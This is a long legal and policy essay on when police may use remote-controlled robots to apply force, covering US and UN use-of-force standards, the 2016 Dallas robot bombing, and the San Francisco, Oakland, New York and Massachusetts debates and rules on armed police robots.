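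In *Barnes*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh made a related argument about fleeing drivers in a separate opinion joined by three colleagues. He accepted that courts should look at the whole encounter, but stressed that an officer has no safe option when a driver flees. If she lets the driver go, he may hurt someone later, and other drivers may learn that fleeing works. If she chases him, bystanders may die, as more than 500 reportedly did in US police chases from 2017 to 2022.

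This is a good argument against any rule that police must always wait when no officer is in danger, but it applies only partly to a siege. A fleeing driver takes the danger with him to places the police can't predict, while a man surrounded in a flat stays where he is, and police can often move other people away from him. A commander with a robot at the door also often has hours to decide, while Kavanaugh's officer had seconds.

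The reason for not waiting also matters. Danger to a hostage can justify lethal force, but overtime pay, a closed road or an exhausted tactical team can't. Those may be good reasons to try something milder. In *Garner* the U.S. Supreme Court held that letting a burglar escape was better than killing him. If police have to let a burglar escape, they can certainly wait all night outside a block of flats when nobody inside is in danger.

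A robot also makes waiting less risky. It can carry a telephone to the door, or show the commander whether anybody is hurt, without sending an officer into the line of fire. A police force that owns one will find it harder to argue that its only choices were to storm the flat or do nothing.

### Warnings and the chance to surrender

*Garner* requires a warning before deadly force where feasible. California requires officers to make reasonable efforts to identify themselves as police and to warn that they may use deadly force, unless they have good grounds to believe that the person already knows. The United Nations principles add that the warning must be clear and leave the person enough time to obey it.

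The UN principles let officers skip the warning in some situations, including when giving it would put them at undue risk. A robot largely removes that reason, because it can talk through a door without anyone standing in front of it. Officers can still skip the warning when it would endanger other people. If a man is holding a knife to a hostage's throat, announcing that the robot is about to fire might make him use the knife.

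A robot that can only deliver a weapon can't meet these duties unless officers have some other way to talk to the suspect. Its loudspeaker has to be audible through a closed door and over a barking dog or a television. The officer speaking through it has to identify herself as police, because a man who hears something mechanical in the hallway may not know who sent it. Zhu and colleagues point out that people don't have the settled expectations about robots' behavior that they have about other people's. Someone who sees an officer lower her gun understands what it means, but it is much less clear what he should conclude when a robot lowers its arm.

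An armed suspect needs to know how to surrender. "Come out with your hands up" is a poor instruction if a robot is blocking the door. A better one would tell him where to leave the gun, which way to walk and what the robot will do while he walks.

The robot's microphone then has to be on so that the operator can hear his answer. He may shout that he is coming out, that he has broken his leg or that there is a child in the bedroom. If he doesn't respond, the operator shouldn't assume that he is refusing, because he may be deaf or too confused to follow orders. The California Legislature cited an estimate that people with disabilities are involved in a third to a half of all fatal encounters with police.

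The operator also needs to see the suspect's hands, in poor light and possibly through tear gas. If he covers the lens, as the man in Lubbock may have done with his sheet, she can't tell whether he has surrendered unless another camera or an officer has a clear view of him. When she can't see or hear him, she should treat that as a reason to hold back unless somebody else's life is in immediate danger.

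The officer controlling the robot also needs to be able to stop the use of force. A warning does little good if the weapon will go off anyway once the robot reaches the room. Stopping is easier with a charge set off by hand than with one on a timer, and easier with a Taser than with gas, which nobody can take back once it is released.

### The man in the flat

In the invented siege described earlier, where a robot is at an armed man's door and his neighbour is missing, much depends on who is in danger. Suppose the police could fit the robot with a lethal weapon as well as pepper spray.

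In one version, the suspect shoots only at the robot, and his bullets hit the machine or a concrete stairwell. None of the rules allow police to kill him for this. He is resisting and may have committed a serious crime, but no person is in immediate danger. His willingness to fire his gun gives the officers good reason to stay behind cover, but it doesn't show that he would shoot at a person.

Pepper spray is harder to judge. A US court might accept it after a clear warning, because the suspect is armed and resisting arrest. The case for using it is still weak if the police can wait, and weaker if the missing neighbour might be inside and breathe it too. The simplest response is to back the robot away from the door, which may even stop the shooting.

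In another version, his neighbour is missing and he may be holding her hostage, but she could also be somewhere else. Her absence alone isn't probable cause to believe that he is about to kill her, and it falls well short of California's requirement that he have the ability, opportunity and apparent intent to do so immediately. The police urgently need to find out where she is, so they should use the robot's camera and microphone before they consider its weapons. Force is also more dangerous when there may be a hostage, because an explosive or a badly aimed shot could kill her.

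Now suppose the operator sees him on the video, holding the gun to the neighbour's head and counting down. Lethal force would probably be lawful under all the rules, even without a warning, if nothing less would work in time. But the robot may not be able to save the neighbour. Pepper spray may make him pull the trigger, and the bomb, the only lethal weapon available, would kill them both.

In the last version, he is firing through the wall into the flat next door, where a family is lying on the floor. No officer is in danger, but he is about to kill someone, so police may use lethal force if nothing less would stop him in time. They don't have to start a long negotiation when he stops to reload.

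If the gunman stops firing, whether police may kill him depends on the jurisdiction. After ten minutes without a shot, a federal court could still find that a reasonable officer would expect him to start again, much as the Supreme Court did with the driver in its 2014 car-chase case. In California, police would need evidence that he was about to fire immediately, and his earlier shots would be only part of that evidence. By then they may also have been able to get the family out, which would remove the main reason for killing him.

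The case is harder if he was aiming at the robot and the bullets went through the wall. The family is in just as much danger, and police may act to stop it, but they sent the robot that drew his fire. If moving the robot away would end the danger, it is hard to call killing him necessary. *Barnes* left open whether the decision to send the robot would count against the police in court.

### Dallas

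Under the US constitutional test, the Dallas police probably acted lawfully when they killed Micah Johnson. He had murdered five officers, was resisting with a gun, and had started shooting again after hours of fighting and talking. Officers were still nearby. Few American judges would likely find that he posed no serious threat to others.

The justification has to rest on that threat. *Garner* also allows police to kill a dangerous suspect to stop him escaping, but Johnson was cornered. Brown used the robot because of the danger to a police sniper, but that danger cannot legally justify killing Johnson, because the police could avoid it by not sending a sniper.

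The allowance for split-second decisions hardly helps the police here, because the commanders had time to work out a plan and Brown had time to consider it. A court should still have judged the decision on what they knew that night, but it had no reason to excuse haste.

In 2016 the federal courts covering Texas still used the narrow approach that the Supreme Court later rejected in *Barnes*. A court following it would have focused on whether Johnson was threatening anyone at the moment of the explosion. The broader approach would probably have helped the police, because the court would also have considered the murders and the renewed shooting. It would have considered whatever he said to the negotiators too, which might have helped either side.

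Under California's rule the case would be closer. If Johnson was still firing, or was plainly about to, the threat was imminent even though the police took a quarter of an hour to prepare. If he was sitting behind a brick wall with nobody in range, Brown's certainty that he meant to kill again would not have been enough on its own to justify killing him. The UN standard would be harder to meet, because the police would have to show that killing him was unavoidable and that they couldn't have contained him any longer. The police also seem to have had no rule for using a robot this way, a gap of the kind General Comment 36 warns against. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that a robot should only replace lethal force with something milder, which would have ruled out the bomb.

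It is not publicly clear whether anyone warned Johnson that the police were about to kill him, though they could have done so by telephone. The police could argue that a warning would have given him time to shoot the robot or move, and that after a long gunfight he already knew they might kill him. Both arguments are reasonable, but without the negotiation transcripts, outsiders can't tell whether he had a last chance to surrender.

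## How city councils decide what police robots may do

San Francisco's police had owned robots for more than a decade before anyone in the city wrote a rule on whether officers could use one to kill. An elected council can settle that question in advance at a public meeting, whereas the police chief in Dallas had to settle it during a siege.

Elected officials have much less power over police robots in New York City than in California. Local police in California need elected officials to vote their approval before they acquire a robot or use one in a new way. New York City's police must publish a policy for each kind of robot, but they can then go ahead even if the city council objects.

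### How the vote works in California

California's Assembly Bill 481 (AB 481), passed in 2021, requires local police to seek approval for "military equipment". According to the California Department of Justice's *Guidance for Preparing Assembly Bill 481 “Military Equipment” Use Policies* (2024), the term covers fifteen categories of equipment, whether or not the items came from the military or resemble what soldiers use. The first category is unmanned, remotely piloted ground and air vehicles, so a bomb-disposal robot and a small camera drone can both count.

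The police begin by writing a use policy. For each robot model, they must describe what it can do, how many they want, what it costs, what officers may use it for, which legal rules apply and what training operators need. They must also explain who will check that officers follow the policy and how the public can complain. They post the draft online at least 30 days before any public hearing.

The draft policy then goes to the elected body that oversees the force, usually the city council for a city police department and the county's board of supervisors for a sheriff. Its members discuss the draft at an open meeting, hear public comments and vote. Under California Government Code Sections 7070 to 7075, they may approve the policy only if they find that the equipment is necessary because no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe, and that the policy will protect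 the public's welfare, safety and civil rights. If the police want to buy the equipment, it must be reasonably cost-effective, and if they broke an earlier policy, they must have corrected the violation.

Every year after that, the police report how they used each model, what it cost and what complaints they received. They hold a public meeting about the report within 30 days, and the council votes on whether to renew its approval. If some of the equipment no longer meets the conditions, the council has to withdraw its approval or change the policy.

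Police also need a new council vote before they use equipment they already own for a purpose or in a way the council has not approved. A department with permission to use a robot to inspect suspicious packages could not lawfully use it to kill a suspect, as Dallas police did.

Robots that police already had when the law took effect in January 2022 needed approval too. Police had to start seeking approval by 1 May 2022, and if the council had not approved the policy within 180 days of receiving it, police had to stop using the robots. As a result, councils across California debated robots in 2022 that their police had owned for years.

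### San Francisco's vote to allow lethal robots

The San Francisco police had 17 robots in 2022, 12 of which worked. One was the same model that Dallas police had used, according to Mission Local (2022), a San Francisco news site. The department's first draft of its robot policy did not mention lethal force. Aaron Peskin, chair of the Rules Committee of the city's elected Board of Supervisors, added a sentence: "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person."

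A week later the police crossed it out and wrote instead that robots could be a "deadly force option" when loss of life was imminent and the risk outweighed any other force option they had. This wording is unclear, because a risk can't outweigh an option. Peskin accepted the change because the police had persuaded him that lethal force might sometimes be the only choice. The committee approved the draft unanimously.

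The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) ruled out fitting robots with guns but described one that could carry an explosive charge to break into a building where an armed person was hiding. The charge would "incapacitate or disorient" the person, and might kill them. The police chief, William Scott, said mass violence was becoming more common and called such a robot a last resort. The department had no detailed plan for using a robot this way.

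The full board debated the policy for more than two hours on 29 November 2022. Assistant Chief David Lazar gave the 2017 Las Vegas mass shooting as an example of when police might need a lethal robot, according to Axios' *New ordinance lets police robots use lethal force* (2022).

Supervisor Hillary Ronen proposed requiring police to try other options before killing someone with a robot. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Board of Supervisors Meeting Minutes* (2022) record that Peskin seconded her motion, then changed his mind, and that it failed by six votes to five. Peskin offered a milder version that would let police use a robot to kill if they had tried other kinds of force or de-escalation without success, or had considered them and concluded they would not work.

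EFF objected that the "or" let police meet the condition without trying anything else first. It was right about the wording. But Ronen's version would have been hard to follow in the emergency the police described, because officers facing a man who is shooting into a crowd may have no time to try something they expect to fail.

Peskin also proposed that only three officials could approve lethal force by a robot: the chief of police, the assistant chief of operations and the deputy chief of special operations. At Ronen's request, the supervisors voted on this clause separately, and all eleven supported it. They then passed the amended policy by eight votes to three, with Ronen, Dean Preston and Shamann Walton voting against.

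Under the three-official clause, the robot's operator could no longer approve force, and neither could the incident commander unless he or she was one of the three officials. Chief Brown's decision in Dallas would have satisfied the clause. Opponents of armed robots could vote for it because it made the policy stricter. But it did not require the approving official to see the robot's video or speak to the operator, and it included no instructions for officers who could not reach any of the three.

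### The reversal a week later

A San Francisco ordinance needs two votes at separate meetings, and the second is usually a formality. This time the first vote made national news, and protesters gathered outside City Hall the day before the second vote.

On 6 December the supervisors voted six to five for Peskin's motion to remove the previous week's amendment. But the amendment only modified the police department's own sentence, so removing it would apparently have restored that sentence, which allowed robots to kill. Ronen and Walton voted against the motion even though they opposed lethal robots. The supervisors unanimously cancelled the vote, then voted eight to three for a new version that added the words "robots will not be used as a deadly force option", according to the *Board of Supervisors Meeting Minutes* (2022) for that day.

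Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022), a reprinted Associated Press story, describes the vote for the ban as unanimous. But the supervisors decided the robot question by eight to three before voting unanimously on the whole equipment ordinance.

Five supervisors had changed sides in a week. One of them, Gordon Mar, said he did not think that arming robots and "giving them license to kill will keep us safer", according to KQED's *In Reversal, SF Temporarily Bans Police From Using Robots to Kill*. In the final vote on 13 December, only Matt Dorsey, a former police spokesperson, opposed the ordinance.

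### San Francisco's rule in 2026

KQED called the ban temporary because the supervisors had also sent a copy of the robot policy back to Peskin's committee for more work. Four years later, the ban is still in the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*. On 30 June, all eleven supervisors passed the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Resolution No. 390-26* (2026), which approved the department's latest yearly report and let the department keep using its equipment.

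The ban covers only deadly force, whereas Peskin's original sentence would have stopped police using robots for any force against a person. Police may still send robots to arrests, searches under a warrant and "critical incidents", which include sieges and potentially violent demonstrations. The section on robots does not forbid less-lethal weapons.

It is also unclear whether the ban covers the explosive charge that started the dispute. In their 2022 statement, the police classed the charge as "intermediate" force that would count as deadly only if it caused serious injury or death. A chief could argue that a charge meant to stun someone was never a deadly force option. That argument should fail, given what the supervisors had just debated, but clearer wording in the ban would have prevented it.

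### Oakland's shotgun robot

Police in Oakland, across the bay, had tried something similar a few weeks earlier. Their bomb squad had a device called a PAN disrupter, which attaches to a robot and uses a blank shotgun shell to blast a suspected bomb with pressurised water. At a September 2022 meeting with civilians from the Oakland Police Commission, which oversees the department, police acknowledged that they could load the device with live rounds in an emergency.

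The commissioners were sceptical. One pointed out that an officer could shoot someone far more easily with an ordinary gun, according to KTVU's *Oakland police no longer considering getting robots armed with shotguns*. Government Technology reported that the police still wanted the option in October, but they dropped the plan within a week of it making the news (EFF, 2022). The department's only explanation was that, after talks with the chief, it "no longer wanted to explore that particular option". It told Mission Local that it hoped to return to the idea.

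Elected officials never had to vote on the proposal. But AB 481 required the police to write down what their equipment was for, which revealed that a tool for disabling bombs could also fire at people. San Francisco's police also have two PAN disrupters. Their policy groups the devices with explosive tools for opening doors, and permits the whole group for hostage rescues and "encounters with barricaded suspects".

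### New York's robot dog

New York's police began testing Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot in late 2020 and called it Digidog. It had cameras and lights but no weapon. Police officials argued that it would keep officers out of danger and that it cost less than robots they already used, according to Police Magazine. Many New Yorkers found it creepy. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called such machines "robotic surveillance ground drones". In April 2021 the police ended the trial months early and cancelled a $94,200 contract.

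Straight Arrow's *NYPD deploys K5 robot to patrol subway station* recounts that during the dispute, city council member Ben Kallos introduced a bill to ban the police from ever using armed robots. The bill never became law. The police had given up Digidog without a council vote and needed none to bring it back, which they did in April 2023 under a new mayor, Eric Adams. Officials argued, according to Security Magazine, that anyone whose relative was a hostage would want the police to have the robot.

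The council did have some say over the robot through the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act, or POST Act, a 2020 law it had passed to cover equipment that can collect information such as sound, video or a person's location. At least 90 days before using a new kind of surveillance technology, the police must post a draft policy describing what it can do, who may use it and what happens to the data. The public has 45 days to comment. The police commissioner considers the comments and finalizes the policy without needing approval from anyone outside the police, then sends it to the mayor and the council's speaker and posts it online within another 45 days.

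The NYPD could avoid even the 90-day wait by treating a new machine as a variation on an old one. When it wanted to try the Knightscope K5 patrol robot in 2023, it added a note to its existing camera policy, *Situational Awareness Cameras* (2023), describing the K5 as an autonomous security robot on a seven-month trial. The K5 carries cameras, but it also weighs about 400 pounds and moves among passengers, which raises questions that don't apply to a camera on a wall.

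The council closed this gap in April 2025. The New York City Council's *Local Law 56 of 2025* (2025) requires a new policy for any technology with a different function, and gives "cameras attached to autonomous robots" as an example. The police must also look for evidence of physical hazards every year and name the manufacturer and product, unless that would endanger someone or interfere with an investigation. A companion law lets the city's Department of Investigation, an independent watchdog, request a full list of the police's surveillance technology. According to the New York City Council's *City Council Passes Expanded POST Act Legislative Package to Strengthen Transparency* (2025), the watchdog's earlier audits had found that reports were incomplete and that the police used some tools without fully disclosing them.

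In February 2026, near the end of the 270 days it had to comply with the change, the NYPD published *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), a separate policy with operating rules for Digidog and two other models that it had previously listed under cameras.

The POST Act is still a surveillance law, though. It applies to Digidog because the robot has a camera, and it would apply in the same way if the robot also had a gun. The police would have to disclose their rules for using the robot, but if the council disliked those rules, it could stop them only by passing another law.

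In Los Angeles, the city council did vote on the same kind of robot. The Los Angeles Police Foundation, a private charity that supports the police, offered to pay about $278,000 for one. In May 2023, after months of delay and protest, the council accepted the gift by eight votes to four and asked the police for quarterly reports on its use. The robot was unarmed, so the dispute was mainly about surveillance and where the police would use it.

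### What people argued about

Supporters of armed robots cited rare emergencies to make their case. The Las Vegas shooting was a poor example, because the gunman fired from the 32nd floor of a hotel for about ten minutes and killed himself before police broke into his room. A bomb squad would have struggled to get a robot there in time. The ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco’s Killer Robot Debate* reports that when supervisors questioned the police about such massacres, it became clear that a lethal robot would not have been a safe or effective response. Dallas, where the police had time to prepare, is a much better example, but it is still the only one in the United States.

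The argument doesn't fail just because these cases are rare. Police keep plenty of equipment that they hope never to use, and a rule that does no harm in most years might one day save an officer's life. But their rarity does mean that the case for armed robots depends on the robots never being used in ordinary police work.

Officer safety is a strong reason for police to have robots, but a weaker reason to arm them. An unarmed robot already keeps officers away from a gunman's door, so adding a weapon makes officers safer only if they would otherwise have to go in and use force themselves. Supporters in New York and San Francisco tended to conflate the two arguments. For example, San Francisco Mayor London Breed defended the lethal-force policy by saying that the robots were "not trained to shoot people".

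Opponents feared that police would gradually use armed robots more widely. EFF called this "mission creep" and pointed out that San Francisco's draft let police take robots to every arrest and every search under a warrant. The draft limited lethal force to threats to life, but it didn't require police to keep armed robots at the station until such a threat arose.

San Francisco's supervisors approved the use of police robots in searches from the start, although 48 Hills' *Cops used robots for search warrants, and now want a robot dog* (2024) presented it as alarming. In the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the police reported using small throwable camera robots only seven times that year, with no injuries, and using their larger robots only for training. They came to use drones much more widely, with the supervisors' approval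 under a separate ordinance. The policy that took effect in January 2023 did not include any drones, and by the end of 2025 the police had 98.

Some objectors did not trust the police with the robots. The local group Wealth and Disparities in the Black Community wrote to the supervisors that it did not trust the department with lethal robots because of its record with Black and brown residents. The ACLU of Northern California argued that talk of massacres distracts from the ordinary use of military equipment, mostly in searches and similar operations that fall hardest on the same residents. A careful rule about emergencies does little to answer this, because the objectors doubt that police will follow the rule or be punished for breaking it.

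The group also complained that, although it worked on police violence every day, it had learned of the vote only a few days beforehand. The Rules Committee had put the policy on its agenda at six meetings since July. The notice required by AB 481 evidently did not reach some of the people most concerned, who found out from the news.

Even critics of the police disagree about whether such votes help. *Lessons from San Francisco's killer robot debate*, from the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organisation, acknowledges the view that AB 481 makes military-style policing seem normal by giving it official approval. It responds that police were acquiring the equipment anyway, and that people can't oppose what they don't know about. The San Francisco case supports AFSC's response, because without the law Peskin would probably have had no draft to amend.

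### Yearly votes on drones

Most votes under AB 481 get far less attention than San Francisco's 2022 vote, and many are now about drones. The San Francisco police department's 2025 report, which the supervisors approved in June 2026, put drone costs at $5,277,107 and listed plans to look into buying more, including new models. The police had published the report in January, held two public meetings in February and presented it to the city's Police Commission in March.

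The supervisors followed the procedure and none voted against the report, but it is less clear how closely they read it. The law requires figures for the whole calendar year, but the police gave a total of about 1,122 drone deployments for January to August only, with a link to separate flight logs. In the section on submachine guns, they gave the answer for 2024.

City councils have sometimes had difficulty getting a report at all. In May 2024 Supervisor Preston complained that the police had not delivered the report due that year, in apparent breach of state law, according to 48 Hills' *SF cops haven’t disclosed the latest in military gear* (2024). The police kept using their robots in the meantime.

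### Where a council's power runs out

A council that controls only the police budget can't stop police from accepting donated equipment. AB 481 addresses this by requiring approval before police borrow or lease equipment, or seek or accept it as a donation. A private police foundation funded San Francisco's drones through a gift in kind, and the supervisors voted on it. But the law requires equipment to be cost-effective only when police buy it, so donated equipment is exempt even though the city may have to pay for repairs and training for years. New York's POST Act also covers donated equipment, but it only requires police to publish a policy.

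A city council also can't control every police force that works in its city. San Francisco's sheriff, for example, has a separate equipment policy, which the same Board of Supervisors reviewed in April 2026 in its *Resolution accepting the Sheriff's Office's Military Equipment Use Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026). State forces such as the California Highway Patrol must write a policy, publish it and send it to the governor, but no elected body votes on it. AB 481 does not cover federal agencies.

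Neighbouring police forces are a more likely way around a local ban, because forces often help each other in sieges. Under AB 481, a city's police need the council's approval before they work with another force that is using military equipment in the city. San Francisco's policy gives that approval in advance for several situations, including emergencies that require outside help. If a neighbouring force brought an armed robot to such an emergency, the city's ban might not stop it. Only a state law could bind both forces, and some states have banned certain weapons on drones or robots altogether.

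The list of equipment can have gaps too, because the police write the first version. San Francisco's list left out 375 semi-automatic rifles because the chief considered them standard issue, which AB 481 exempts. Lawyers at civil rights groups disputed this, but the published policy still lists only the other 233 rifles. The wording of the law could also leave out some robots. It covers unmanned vehicles that are "remotely piloted", so police might argue that a patrol robot that steers itself doesn't count. The law would still cover that robot if it were armed, because it includes armed vehicles "of any kind". A council can also choose to bring any other equipment under the law.

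The hardest case is a weapon that nobody thought of in advance. Jennifer Tu, who tracked the new policies for the American Friends Service Committee, told Mission Local that most California police departments had not mentioned force by robots at all. Under AB 481, those departments should not be able to use it, since police need approval for each new purpose and manner of use. But many policies permit robots in broad terms, as San Francisco's does for "critical incidents", and a commander facing a gunman could claim that this wording allowed force. In New York, police who used a robot this way would have failed to disclose a use of it, which is a much smaller offence than killing someone without permission.

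Even a clear ban has to be enforced, and AB 481 sets no penalty for officers who break a policy. The policy itself must name any sanctions. In San Francisco, the department's internal affairs unit investigates and the police chief decides the punishment, up to a ten-day suspension. Anything more severe goes to the Police Commission. If the chief approved the robot himself, as Brown did in Dallas, he could hardly judge the case fairly. The city's Department of Police Accountability, a civilian agency, would then be responsible for bringing charges before the commission.

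## Which weapons a police robot may carry

A state legislature can set one weapon rule for every police force in the state, including a neighbouring force that comes to help at a siege. The most detailed attempt is a Massachusetts bill that would ban police from using any armed robot against a person, whether it carried tear gas or a bomb. The state House of Representatives passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 in May 2026, but it does not appear to have become law by the start of December.

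Lawmakers have four broad options. They can ban weapons on police robots, allow only less-lethal ones, allow lethal force in emergencies that the rule names, or write no special rule and rely on the general law on force. The table applies each option to things police have done or considered doing with robots. "Allowed" means only that no robot rule forbids the action, and officers would still need a lawful reason to use force.

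| Rule | Example | Tear gas or a Taser | A bomb meant to kill | Driving the robot onto someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weapons against people | Massachusetts bill H.5444 | Banned | Banned | Banned if it restrains the person |
| Less-lethal weapons only | North Dakota, for drones | Allowed | Banned | Not covered |
| Lethal force in named emergencies | San Francisco's draft of November 2022 | Allowed | Allowed in those emergencies | Not covered |
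| No special rule | Dallas in 2016 | General law on force | General law on force | General law on force |

No US state or city seems to have a rule in force that lets police use robots to kill in specified emergencies. San Francisco came closest in 2022, when its Board of Supervisors voted for such a rule but reversed the decision a week later. Most places have no special rule on arming police robots.

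### What the Massachusetts bill would ban

The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (H.5444, 2026) broadly defines a "robotic device" as one that can move or fly and that operates at a distance from its operator or supervisor, whether it responds to commands, sensor data or both. This covers both a bomb-disposal robot controlled by joystick and a patrol robot that steers itself, so police could not argue, as they might in California, that a self-steering machine falls outside the law.

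The bill defines a "weapon" as anything designed to kill, injure or incapacitate people, or to threaten them with such harm. Its examples are firearms, chemical agents, impact projectiles, weaponized lasers and explosives. Tasers are not listed, but they would count because they are designed to incapacitate people. The bill treats lethal and less-lethal weapons alike, so courts would not have to decide how dangerous pepper spray is.

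Under the main ban, nobody may knowingly make, modify, sell, transfer, possess or operate a robot fitted with a weapon. Because the ban covers possession, a police department could not keep an armed robot in storage in case of a massacre. A first offence would carry 18 months to five years in custody, and a fourth could carry 15 years.

Another clause of the bill covers robots without weapons. It would ban anyone from using a robot to threaten a crime, criminally harass someone, or physically restrain someone, or try to. It applies "whether or not acting under color of law", meaning with official power, so it includes police on duty. Under the bill, pinning a man under a robot, as the operator did in Lubbock, would probably be a crime in Massachusetts, with a sentence of up to two and a half years. The bill's police exemption would not protect the operator, because it covers only police possession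 and use of robots with weapons or bomb-disposal tools.

This bill might not apply, though, if the operator rammed the man's legs and knocked him over. That may not count as restraining him, and a robot's tracks are not designed to injure people. The general law on police force would still apply. It is also unclear whether parking a robot across a doorway would count as trying to restrain the person inside.

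### What police could still do

The bill would let police use an armed robot for three purposes: to destroy, defuse or dispose of explosives or suspected explosives; to destroy property "when there is an imminent threat of death or serious bodily injury"; and to test such robots and train with them. The training clause seems to contain a mistake, because it refers to the property clause and to itself but not to the explosives clause. Read literally, it would let officers practise destroying property but not disposing of bombs.

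The emergency exemption is much narrower than press accounts suggest. The Daily Hampshire Gazette reported that police could still use weaponized robots "for bomb disposal or imminent threats". The law firm Mintz also described an exemption for emergencies with imminent threats in *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*. A reader could easily conclude that police may send an armed robot after a gunman.

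But the text permits police only to destroy property, and only when there is an imminent threat. Police could use a robot to blow a door off its hinges and reach a hostage, but they could not use the same charge against the hostage-taker, however many lives were at stake.

The Massachusetts bill would therefore ban the robot with pepper spray at the door of the flat, even if the man inside were firing through the wall at a family. It would also ban using a robot to deliver a bomb, as in Dallas, or tear gas, as in Lubbock. Officers could still use gas or a rifle themselves. The bill restricts how police deliver force, and general law would still determine when they may use it.

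The exemption leaves a serious ambiguity about whether police may use a robot to destroy an object when they know that doing so will probably hurt someone. For example, they could blow a hole in a thin wall with a gunman standing behind it and say that their purpose was to destroy the wall. San Francisco's police described a similar charge in 2022, but they openly intended it to incapacitate or disorient the person inside, which would make it force against a person. Police planning the same explosion under the Massachusetts bill would have a reason to describe its purpose differently. The bill directs the state's secretary of public safety to write regulations on permitted uses, which could require officers to check that nobody is within range of the blast.

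### Warrants, reports and lawsuits

Police would need a warrant to send an armed robot onto private property or use it for surveillance whenever an officer would need one to do the same. The usual exceptions for officers, such as emergencies, would also apply to robots. A warrant to enter or watch would not itself authorize force against anyone police find.

This clause, too, is narrower than supporters and reporters have said. It covers only robots with a weapon or "disrupter technology", a term for bomb-disposal tools that the bill doesn't define, so it doesn't apply to ordinary camera drones. Yet the Daily Hampshire Gazette wrote that police would need a warrant to use a drone on private property or to track people. The bill's sponsors once intended a broader rule. When they filed an earlier version, the ACLU of Massachusetts said it would require a warrant for any robot to enter private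 property, except in emergencies.

The narrower clause would have very little effect. Police could use armed robots only on bombs, on property in an emergency, and in training, so they would hardly ever have a lawful reason to use one for surveillance.

Each police force would report to the state every quarter on every use of a robot with a weapon or disrupter. The report would give the date and time, the target and objective, whether the robot had a weapon, which permitted reason applied and whether police had a warrant. The state would publish the information once a year. This would be much better than now, when people may learn of a robot's use of force only because someone filmed it. But the report would not have to name the person who approved the use, and police would not have to report pinning someone under an unarmed robot.

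The bill would also let any individual sue over a violation, for money or a court order to stop it, and winners would recover their legal fees. Private suits matter because prosecutors depend on police for most of their cases and may be reluctant to charge an officer.

### Where the bill stands

Only one member of the House voted against H.5444, and according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette he did not speak on it. Michael Day, who introduced the bill on the floor, talked about military drones, a Tennessee man who had prepared to attack an energy substation with a drone bomb, and an Arizona teenager who had planned to bomb a Pride parade. These are good reasons to stop civilians from arming drones, but they have little to do with whether police should be able to use a robot to put tear gas through a window, which is where the bill would probably change police practice most. The vote is therefore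 weak evidence that legislators had thought that question through.

The bill then went to the Senate's Ways and Means Committee and was still there at the end of August, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *MA H5444* (2026). On 23 July the Senate instead added a similar ban to a large economic development bill that also covers housing, happy hours and cryptocurrency kiosks.

The Senate's summary, reprinted on state senator Will Brownsberger's website in *Economic Development Bill* (2026), mentions only one use for police, destroying or defusing bombs "with a proper warrant". The amendment itself may contain more. If it doesn't also allow police to destroy property, they could not use an armed robot even to blow open a door and reach a hostage.

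The House had passed its own economic development bill, so the two chambers have to negotiate a common text. Major bills were usually due by the end of July, but new rules let a bill that both chambers have passed stay in negotiation into December, according to GBH's *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (2026), which lists the economic development bill among those still pending. Neither chamber held a roll call in the last week of November, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026), and no agreed text seems to have emerged by then.

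The robot ban has a reasonable chance of becoming law because each chamber has now approved a version of it. But the Senate also attached a robotics ban to an economic bill in 2024, according to Senator Mike Moore's *Senate Approves $2.86 Billion to Boost Life Sciences*, and that ban never became law.

### Rules that ban only lethal weapons

North Dakota's 2015 police drone bill originally banned all weapons on drones. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts, a lobbyist sympathetic to the police and the drone industry got the wording changed at the last minute to allow less-lethal weapons. The resulting law forbids police to authorize drones armed with lethal weapons. It appears to still be in force, and it does not mention ground robots.

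Other states' drone laws go further. Virginia generally forbids state and local agencies to deploy a weaponized drone, and Vermont bans anyone from fitting a drone with a dangerous or deadly weapon. But these laws also apply only to aircraft, so Dallas police could have driven their robot up to Johnson without breaking them.

A ban that covers only lethal force, such as San Francisco's, prohibits the least common use of force by police robots. US police have used robots to deliver tear gas more often than to kill, and the law sometimes allows police to use a milder weapon on someone who is only resisting arrest.

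"Less-lethal" also describes a weapon's intended effect, which can differ from its actual effect. A Taser can make someone fall down a flight of stairs. Gas can fill a room that a person with asthma can't leave. An officer in the room might notice the stairs or hear the wheezing, but an operator with one camera may not. If the person dies, police can argue that they never used the robot for lethal force, because they chose a weapon that usually doesn't kill.

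Weapon rules of this kind also don't cover harm done with the robot itself. A bomb-disposal robot isn't designed to injure people, so under most definitions it isn't a weapon, lethal or otherwise, but an operator can crush someone's hand with it. A drone flown into someone's face at speed raises the same problem. The simplest solution is to regulate the force police use with a robot as well as the weapons they attach to it. Aaron Peskin's original sentence in San Francisco, which banned any use of force by a robot against any person, would have covered gas, Tasers and ramming.

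### The federal rule on armed drones

Federal law adds a limit on drones but none on ground robots. Since 2018 it has been illegal to fly a drone armed with a "dangerous weapon" without the FAA's permission, with a civil penalty of up to $25,000. A dangerous weapon is one that can readily cause death or serious injury. A gun plainly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a Taser or pepper spray does.

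The law therefore gives an aviation regulator a say over some police weapons. The regulator understands the dangers of falling aircraft and crowded airspace, but it has no particular expertise in when police should use force. Its approval of an armed police drone would show that the drone was safe to fly, but wouldn't settle whether a city should want one.

Some members of Congress want to make it easier for police to get permission to fly armed drones. Senator Jim Justice of West Virginia introduced the De-escalation Drone Pilot Program Act in 2026. It would set up an FAA trial of police drones armed with weapons "such as a taser" for active shootings, hostage situations and similar dangers, and would require a streamlined approval process for tactical teams. Troy Nehls, a Texas Republican, and Don Davis, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a matching bill in the House. The bill calls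 these weapons "non-lethal", although no one can guarantee that a Taser won't kill.

### The case for less-lethal weapons

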